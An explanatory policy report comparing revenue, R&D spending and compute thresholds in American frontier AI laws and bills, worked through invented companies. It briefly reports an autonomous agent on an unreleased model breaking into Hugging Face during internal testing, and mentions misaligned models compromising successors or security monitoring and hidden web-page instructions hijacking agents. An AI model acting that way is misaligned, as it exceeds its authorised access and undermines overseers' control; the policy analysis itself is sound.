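# Revenue, R&D spending and valuation as tests of which AI developers matter for safety

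## What a financial screen is and what it is meant to find

A financial screen is a rule that places legal duties on companies above a financial threshold, such as $500 million in annual revenue. Such rules are common outside technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, gives two examples from the United States. Banks with $250 billion or more in total assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from record-keeping duties under federal wage law.

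Lawmakers now apply financial screens to artificial intelligence too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, reserves some of its duties for developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed federal rules for any developer of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These measures address severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their operators' control.

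### Frontier developers and training compute

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on any subject, unlike one that only predicts the shapes of proteins. How near the highest capability a model must be is a matter of choice. Toner and Fist, who reported on a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguish a "thin" frontier, which holds only models of unprecedented capability or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes systems slightly behind. Some proposals instead apply "frontier" to any model above a fixed level of risk. The group then keeps growing, because a model still counts after better ones overtake it. Toner and Fist prefer a frontier that moves as models improve, where uncertainty about what models can do is greatest.

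Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so most rules start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Most American laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need almost four months of continuous running to reach it. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders have some means of checking it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A rule that relies on both proxies can drift from its purpose.

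Training compute has already become a somewhat less reliable guide to a model's capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this type improve when they use more computing on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. It is also debatable which operations to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for including repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project, since a developer could otherwise leave much of its work uncounted. These difficulties are one reason to look at the developer as well as the model, and money is the most readily available measure of a developer.

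### Why a short list

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. Regulators have few staff who understand the technology, but they could plausibly follow that many firms closely. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are also short of skilled people, and a serious test usually requires the developer's cooperation as well. Researchers who compare safety practices across companies also have to decide which companies to include.

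A financial screen has to identify the developers it covers early. A company knows last year's revenue when it plans this year's training, but it learns how many people use a model only after release. The California working group observes that a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it finds out after deployment that they apply to it. Outsiders should also be able to check the figure. The working group cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

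### Four ways a developer can matter

A developer matters for safety most obviously when it trains the most capable models. New abilities are likely to appear first in the largest training runs, so the developers behind those runs will often be the first to encounter a new danger. They also hold secrets worth stealing. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly, letting a foreign adversary build very strong models.

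Publishing a capable open-weight model matters for a different reason. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. The publisher cannot recall the copies and may not know who uses them. The California working group cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that even a small organisation can produce a hugely influential and potentially risky model.

Some risk arises before any customer sees a model, because developers use capable AI in their own research. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that such use may push capabilities ahead of safety work, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how a fault could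 spread to sound systems if a model that departs from its developer's intentions helps build its successors or monitors the company's defences against intruders. California's law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use for similar reasons.

A model's reach also matters, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. If hundreds of millions of people, companies and government agencies depend on one system, a single successful attack could make many other systems fail at once. An attacker might, for instance, hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. The European Union's AI Act lets the regulator consider a model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

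No single figure tracks all four. Revenue rises with paid use, but a free download may earn nothing, and an unreleased model earns nothing. Research budgets are more closely tied to training and internal use, but are a poor guide to the number of users. A count of users misses a laboratory with no product. There is disagreement over whether money is still a good enough guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a threshold based on research or computing budgets, while the California working group advises against customary company-wide measures that ignore what is distinctive about the AI industry.

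### One company, five figures

The financial figures are easy to confuse, so this example uses an invented company, Tarnfield, to distinguish them. Tarnfield starts work in year 1 with nothing to sell. In year 2 it trains its first model near the frontier and starts selling. On the last day of year 3 it completes its own data centre. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
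|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 0 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Revenue in December alone | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Run rate (December × 12) | 0 | 720 | 2,400 |
| R&D spending | 400 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| Other running costs | 50 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Operating loss | 450 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| New money from investors | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Valuation | 4,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

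Gross revenue is all the money a company earns from customers in a period, before costs. AI-derived revenue is the part that comes from AI products and services. For Tarnfield the two are equal. If a supermarket chain with sales of $50 billion had set up the same laboratory, its gross revenue would pass any threshold on the day the laboratory opened, while its AI-derived revenue would still be zero. Revenue also depends on how a company books sales through partners. Anthropic books the full amount that customers pay through cloud companies and counts the cloud companies' share as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A company that booked only its own share would show lower revenue for the same sales.

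A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's figure scaled up to a full year. Tarnfield's run rate at the end of year 2 is $720 million, more than twice its revenue for that year. Real companies can have similar gaps. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, against revenue of $4.585 billion for the year. The run rate is not a standard accounting measure, and Augment Pulse, a newsletter on private shares, notes that some companies calculate it from recent bookings instead of recent revenue. Using it also means assuming that the recent period is typical. Anthropic's month-on-month growth fell from 88% in February 2026 to 4% in September, according to an analyst's calculation in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

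R&D spending covers researchers' pay and, for an AI developer, the computing used for experiments and training. The computing that answers customers' requests belongs under other running costs, though the same chips may do both jobs in the same week. Tarnfield spends $1.2 billion on R&D in year 2 and takes in a quarter of that. Such a gap is plausible, since OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

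Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tarnfield pays $2 billion for its data centre in year 3, but none of it appears in that year's operating loss. Accountants spread the cost over the asset's working life, so if the data centre lasts five years, Tarnfield will record $400 million a year from year 4. The part of that expense that covers research use counts as R&D. If Tarnfield had rented the same machines, it would have recorded the rent for research as R&D while using them. Two developers with identical laboratories can therefore report different R&D figures in the same year if one owns its chips and the other rents them.

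A company's valuation is the total value of its shares at the price set in its last funding round or on the stock market. In year 2 investors pay Tarnfield $2 billion for a tenth of its shares, which values the company at $20 billion, though it receives only the $2 billion. Valuation reflects expectations, so it can change while the laboratory's work stays the same. In autumn 2026 some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's worth from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, Reuters reported in the Arizona Daily Star.

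These differences determine which developers a rule covers. A threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would exclude Tarnfield in year 2, when it already has a model near the frontier, and cover it based on its year 3 revenue. The same threshold applied to run rate would cover Tarnfield by the end of year 2. A threshold of $1 billion in R&D spending would also cover it in year 2.

### Wrong inclusion and wrong exclusion

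A screen can wrongly include a developer that matters little for safety or wrongly exclude one that matters. A rule based on gross revenue alone would wrongly include the supermarket chain, which has enormous sales but a modest research team. The revenue line wrongly excludes Tarnfield in year 2. Anthropic once had a similar profile, with revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. That year it released Claude 3, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count among the frontier models of the time.

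A rule that requires developers to meet both of two tests selects fewer of them than a rule that requires only one of the two, so it is more likely to exclude developers wrongly and less likely to include them wrongly. Bullock and colleagues trace this effect in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or of similar capability. The final version required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, so capable models that cost less to train would have dropped out as computing became cheaper.

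Wrongly including a company wastes its money on compliance and a regulator's time on reading the results. Wrongly excluding one usually does no harm, but on rare occasions it may do a great deal, because nobody was watching a dangerous developer. Suppose that covering one developer costs the company and regulator a combined $5 million a year, and that the accident to avoid would do $1 billion of damage, one of the figures in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Coverage is then worth the money if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by more than half a percentage point. It surely doesn't for the supermarket chain, but it might for a developer with one of the strongest models in the world. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities.

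The errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Companies that a rule covers needlessly will complain, and so will their investors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports one such complaint, made in October 2026 by the investor David Sacks about Anthropic's draft bill. He objected that the bill, which sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A wrongly excluded developer has no reason to complain and no duty to report, so the regulator may not learn of the error until something goes wrong.

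Covering more developers can make a screen less effective. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a long list would draw officials away from the most serious risks, which is a reasonable concern if the staff stays the same size. Twenty inspectors divided equally among eight developers would be two and a half per developer, but among forty developers they would be only half an inspector each. Unless the inspectors set their own priorities, the most dangerous developer would get no more attention than the supermarket chain.

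## American laws and proposals that use financial thresholds

The wording of a financial threshold affects how many AI developers a regulator has to watch. Such a threshold consists of a measure, an amount, a period, a rule about whose money counts, and a link to a compute threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $500 million in gross revenue for the preceding calendar year. The developer must include the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner. The revenue test is combined with a compute threshold, so a company with enormous sales has no obligations under the law unless it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

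The period a test measures affects how soon it covers a company. A company that makes its first sale in January cannot meet California's threshold until the following January, because the test uses the last full calendar year. A test that totals the past 36 months and is checked monthly can cover a company within weeks of its crossing the threshold. Amounts over 36 months also look larger than they are, since $1 billion over three years averages $333 million a year.

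Most of these rules have tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold has some basic duties, and those that also meet the financial threshold have more. A developer below the financial threshold may therefore still have to report accidents and publish some facts about its models.

### State laws

SB 53 had no revenue threshold at first. California's legislators added one of $100 million in July 2025 to spare startups, then raised it to $500 million that September in response to opposition to the bill. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million, between the two thresholds. If the law had already applied in 2025, Anthropic would have owed the heavier duties that year under the $100 million threshold, but not until the next year under the $500 million one.

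In California, only developers above the threshold must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protect its parameters from theft, and decide on release and internal use. Developers that earn less still have duties. All three state laws require a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

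The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the revenue threshold is meant to apply the heavier tier to "well-resourced frontier developers". On this view, revenue indicates whether a company can afford the extra work, and compute indicates how dangerous its models might be. But revenue is an imperfect measure even of resources, because a company with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell can afford to write a framework.

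An early version of New York's RAISE Act combined a compute threshold similar to California's with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. That version also covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the output of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording.

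Like the final version of California's SB 1047, New York's old cost test would have let capable models drop out as computing became cheaper. The chips in the previous section's example need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. That costs $100 million at a rental price of $3.60 an hour, but $56 million at $2 an hour, so the same model would fall below New York's old minimum. However, a cost test works before a developer has any customers. Adopting California's wording made New York's law consistent with that of the largest AI state, but it replaced a test of developers' spending with a test of their revenue.

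Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The law defines a large developer much as California's does, but it also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. A developer below the revenue threshold in Illinois therefore avoids all outside inspection, whereas in California it mainly avoids having to write and follow its own framework.

A similar bill, HB 286, failed in Utah. It applied to developers of models above 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it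 back in the coming session.

### From revenue to spending in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, it had two revenue thresholds, both based on the previous calendar year and including affiliates' revenue. A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to provide transparency and incident reports once its revenue exceeded $50 million. Above $500 million, it would also have had to publish a framework and pay a licensed outside body to audit it at least twice a year.

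The lower threshold in the June draft departed from the state laws. California, New York and Illinois apply a revenue test only for large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Under the draft, a developer without sales would have owed no reports, regardless of what models it had trained.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a bill with a different design. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts basic duties on every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on the developer's finances over the preceding 36 months, again with affiliates:

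- A large developer has revenue above $50 million AND at least $1 billion in AI development spending, a category that covers training, security and evaluation however the accounts treat the cost.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion AND at least $10 billion in such spending.

Large developers would have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and register with the Commerce Department. They would also send the department a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether their safety measures were good enough and report at least every six months. The June draft had required this kind of assessment for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

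Whether a developer counts as large under the July bill depends mostly on its spending. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, and a developer with $1 billion to spend will usually pass it soon after it starts selling. Tarnfield, the invented company from the previous section, already counts as large under the bill on the first day of year 3, having earned $300 million and spent $1.6 billion on R&D since its founding. It would not meet California's threshold until a year later.

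The July bill would have the opposite effect on the supermarket chain. Suppose the chain's laboratory trains one model above 10^26 operations and spends $200 million a year. The chain's $50 billion in sales would make it a large developer under California's law and the June draft. But its AI spending over three years would total $600 million, well short of the July bill's $1 billion threshold, so it would owe only the basic duties under that bill. This is a clear improvement, because grocery sales have no bearing on the risk from the model.

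The sponsors have said little about why they changed the measure. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who joined them, came closest to explaining it in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), where he said that "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" would leave smaller innovators free to build. That is a good reason for a spending threshold, since few startups spend $1 billion, but it does not explain why a developer that spends that much should also need revenue before it counts as large. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* attributes narrower limits on state law and sharper rules on auditing and reporting to seven weeks of feedback, but does not mention the thresholds.

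The federal bill includes a standard for judging the thresholds. It would let a Commerce Department official raise them, and it would require that official to aim to cover only developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk." California's stated aim is to find developers with ample resources. The two groups overlap heavily, but a company can have ample resources without posing catastrophic risk, and the federal standard would exclude such a company.

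### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted some flaws.

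Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. She released a summary of a new version on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The financial thresholds could still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the revisions and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

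The rewrite would change how federal and state financial thresholds interact. The July bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If those laws were preempted, the supermarket chain would no longer have its heavier duties, and only the federal test would apply. Under the November version, state laws that protect the public more than the federal one would survive. A developer might then count as large under California law but not under federal law.

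A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It uses two financial tests and no threshold for computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and, when a company offers the system to others, the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

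Counting revenue from a single system has the advantage of excluding income from unrelated businesses, such as groceries and advertising, but it delays coverage. If each new model counts as a new system, one released in March cannot meet the test before the following January, by which time its developer may have replaced it. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was running on an unreleased OpenAI model during an internal test.

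### Proposals from developers and advocates

Anthropic has proposed thresholds since July 2025, when it suggested limiting transparency rules to the largest developers. Its June 2026 proposal combines a compute threshold of 10^25 operations with the two financial tests from the previous section, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Its autumn 2026 draft bill uses the same compute threshold and also lets either revenue or research spending meet the financial test.

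The compute threshold in this proposal is a tenth of the usual one. On the assumptions used above for New York, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, which many companies could afford. The financial test would therefore decide nearly all of which companies the bill covers. This weakens David Sacks' complaint that the bill would reach most of Silicon Valley, because a startup that trains such a model would not be covered unless its AI revenue or research budget also became very large. Sacks would be right only if hundreds of companies reached those sums, which is possible over a decade but far from true today.

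Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has suggested a simpler test: $100 million spent on training in a single year. This is close to New York's old test, but it counts a year's training spending rather than spending on one model, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing its work among several smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also uses a spending threshold, set at $1 billion a year on AI research.

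Anthropic would fall under its own proposed rules, since its 2025 revenue was roughly nine times the $500 million threshold. It would probably also have qualified on its 2024 figures, through the $1 billion threshold for R&D spending. Its revenue and operating loss for that year imply total costs of about $3.4 billion, and R&D needed to be only 30% of that to pass the threshold. OpenAI would also qualify. Americans for Responsible Innovation trains no models, so it would have no obligations.

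Anthropic would be binding itself, which is some evidence of good faith but does not show that the thresholds are right. A company that already has safety staff and a published framework can meet such rules at lower cost than a rival starting from nothing. The research spending test would extend the rules to rivals that have raised a lot of money but sold very little. A regulator might reasonably want that too, for reasons unrelated to competition.

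### A laboratory with no revenue

A hypothetical independent company, Merrowby, shows how these rules differ. It has spent $1.5 billion on AI research and development in each of the past two years. It has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $300 million in the past year. Its researchers use the model every day, but nobody outside the company can, and Merrowby has never had any revenue.

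The table shows each rule as a formula and the result of applying it to Merrowby. "Compute" means the number of operations used to train a model, and "heavier duties" means duties beyond transparency and incident reports.

| Rule | Status | Formula | Covers Merrowby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois: basic duties | Law | compute > 10^26 | Yes |
| California SB 53: heavier duties | Law | compute > 10^26 AND revenue > $500m, previous calendar year, with affiliates | No |
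| New York RAISE Act: heavier duties | Law | as California | No |
| Illinois SB 315: heavier duties | Law | largely as California | No |
| New York RAISE Act, early version | Replaced in March 2026 | compute > 10^26 AND computing cost > $100m | Yes |
| Utah HB 286: heavier duties | Failed | compute > 10^26 AND revenue ≥ $500m a year | No |
| Great American AI Act: basic duties | Draft, June 2026 | compute > 10^26 AND revenue > $50m, previous calendar year, with affiliates | No |
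| Great American AI Act: heavier duties | Draft, June 2026 | compute > 10^26 AND revenue > $500m, same period | No |
| FRONTIER Act: all frontier developers | Bill | compute > 10^26 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Bill | compute > 10^26 AND revenue > $50m AND AI development spending ≥ $1bn, past 36 months, with affiliates | No |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Bill | compute > 10^26 AND revenue > $5bn AND AI development spending ≥ $10bn, same period | No |
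| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | computing cost > $100m AND revenue from the system ≥ $500m, previous year | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Proposal | compute > 10^25 AND (AI revenue > $500m OR AI R&D > $1bn), a year | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Proposal | training spending of $100m in a year | Yes |

Merrowby has spent $3 billion in the past 36 months, three times what the FRONTIER Act requires of a large developer. It still doesn't qualify as one because the Act also requires a level of revenue that Merrowby hasn't reached. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer can qualify through either revenue or research spending, and Merrowby exceeds the spending threshold by half a billion dollars.

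For now, the FRONTIER Act's basic duties would require little of Merrowby. A developer publishes its transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to someone outside. Until then, Merrowby would have to report only critical safety incidents, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. That duty would still be useful, because theft of the model's parameters would count as an incident even if nobody had yet been harmed. The state definitions require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commerce Secretary could also restrict Merrowby's work on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

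But the Secretary would have few ways to learn of such a risk beforehand. Merrowby would not have to provide a quarterly summary of the dangers of internal use, a framework or an audit. Members of the public, including Merrowby's employees, could send a confidential report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that employees who did so would have no protection from dismissal, because the sponsors left out the June draft's whistleblower provisions.

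One argument for waiting until a developer has revenue is that outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. The FRONTIER Act would also cover a developer soon after a launch. Suppose the act has been in force for over a year when Merrowby releases its model on 1 January and starts earning $20 million a month. Its revenue passes $50 million in March, the monthly check on 1 April makes it a large developer, and its framework is due 90 days later, at the end of June. The same sales would total $240 million for the year, so Merrowby would stay below California's threshold throughout the next year too.

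This argument holds for misuse by customers but not for theft or internal use, which can do harm before a model launches. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began with a model that had no customers. Spending is the better signal for these risks. At $1.5 billion a year, Merrowby would pass the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold after eight months.

Changing the AND between revenue and spending to OR would close the gap, but the law would again cover the supermarket chain because of its $50 billion in sales. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by counting only revenue from AI. A simpler fix for the FRONTIER Act would be to delete the $50 million revenue test from the large tier. The chain would still be excluded because it spends too little on AI. The change would add only developers that spend at least $1 billion over three years and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is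 $50 million or less. Merrowby is one, and a non-profit laboratory or a publisher of free open-weight models could be another. If Merrowby belonged to a group with enough revenue to meet the test, it would already count as large, even with the same model and research.

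## Does money track importance for safety?

Merrowby spends $1.5 billion a year on AI but would escape most of the FRONTIER Act's duties because it earns nothing. Whether that is a flaw depends on what a financial screen is supposed to do. The case for one combines four premises:

1. Dangerous capability is expensive to reach.
2. A developer that pays for it shows the expense in its accounts.
3. Outsiders can check accounts more easily than they can check the properties of a model.
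4. Small firms should not have to bear the fixed costs of compliance.

Premises 1 to 3 together support using money to find dangerous developers. If any of the three is false, a financial screen will miss some of those developers. Premise 4 is about fairness and competition, and it could be true even if a developer's finances were unrelated to the danger of its models.

### The case for regulating developers instead of models

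Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a financial threshold by criticising the usual alternative, training compute. California's SB 1047 set a threshold of 10^26 operations to cover the models that would follow GPT-4 and Claude 3. Shortly after the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model work through a problem before answering, rather than making it much larger than GPT-4 as many people had expected. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, though it, like o1-mini, probably fell below the threshold. Developers can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and such a system may be no safer than a single large model.

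Newer estimates support this criticism. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, with 6.6 × 10^25 operations. That is a third below the threshold in most American laws, though Epoch rates the figure as speculative. It estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24. The EU's AI Act and Anthropic's proposal both set their thresholds at 10^25, which is 3% higher, so a small error in the estimate could mean that the model is above them.

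The count itself is also becoming harder to define. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, once took about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share of later stages at 10% to 20%, and many expected it to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a statute would have to settle, besides whether to count repeated work:

- Does the computing that generates artificial training data count?
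- If a model keeps learning after release, does every operation it performs count as training?
- If a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, does the law cover a cheaper model built on that design?

States could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold would have every reason to prefer the answer that kept it below.

Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (cited in Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, 2026). A regulator could raise the threshold, but that would not help if training compute became a worse guide to capability.

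Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that much of the risk comes from the organisation rather than from any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to stop a dangerous release. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, if one is a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model with that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, which regulators supervise as organisations because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators approve them one at a time.

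This argument is convincing about what the duties should cover, but it doesn't show that money should determine who has them. As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a law could cover any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate the whole organisation. California's law partly does this through the frameworks it requires.

Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts work on models trained on broad data with the stated or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks. Because it includes planned spending, the statute would cover Tarnfield, the invented company that spends $1.2 billion on R&D in year 2, from the start of that year. That is before Tarnfield trains its first model near the frontier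 and two years before it meets California's revenue threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan call this wording illustrative. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such threshold to need fewer revisions than a technical one, because the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. They also think legislators without technical training can follow budgets more easily.

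Their sample has no compute threshold, whereas the state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude any company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however much it spends. The evidence against training compute therefore supports replacing the compute threshold, but does little to justify adding a revenue test to it.

The authors consider the objection that developers could split themselves into smaller companies to avoid the rule, but they think courts could deal with this. They are more worried that dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. A threshold that covers only the largest developers would then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary because new dangers would continue to appear at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for the developers it leaves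 out. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This concession weakens their proposal more if capabilities spread quickly.

### How long dangerous capability stays expensive

Staying at the frontier is expensive, as OpenAI's reported costs of $34 billion in 2025 suggest. But the cost of matching a fixed level of capability falls every year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that requires $1 billion of computing today would require about $100 million in two and a half years, even if chips became no cheaper.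 This estimate predates reasoning models, so the current rate could be quite different.

Comparing individual models gives a more recent but rougher picture. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released that December, scores 146. Epoch estimates that training took 5.0 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, about 120 times fewer. At a compute rental price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, the training runs would have cost about $500 million and $4 million.

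This comparison probably exaggerates the saving. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its computing power less efficiently than other leading developers. A count of training operations also leaves out salaries and most failed experiments. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, the gap would still be a factor of 12. A follower can save money because others have already published methods and shown what works, and because it can sometimes train on a leading model's answers.

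Researchers have studied the time lag more than the cost. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's score must be strictly higher. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found a lag of three months, so the gap seems to have widened slightly.

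Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones, and the leading laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tests may also overstate the gap, because evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may provide a degraded version.

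The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured the lag for cyberattacks, one of the dangers these laws address. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) reports that these models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. AISI also simulated attacks on computer networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a Claude model from November 2025.

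The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results may not carry over to well-protected companies. The institute also didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. More importantly, it matched them with closed models released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. The institute does not claim that open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capability as of October 2026.

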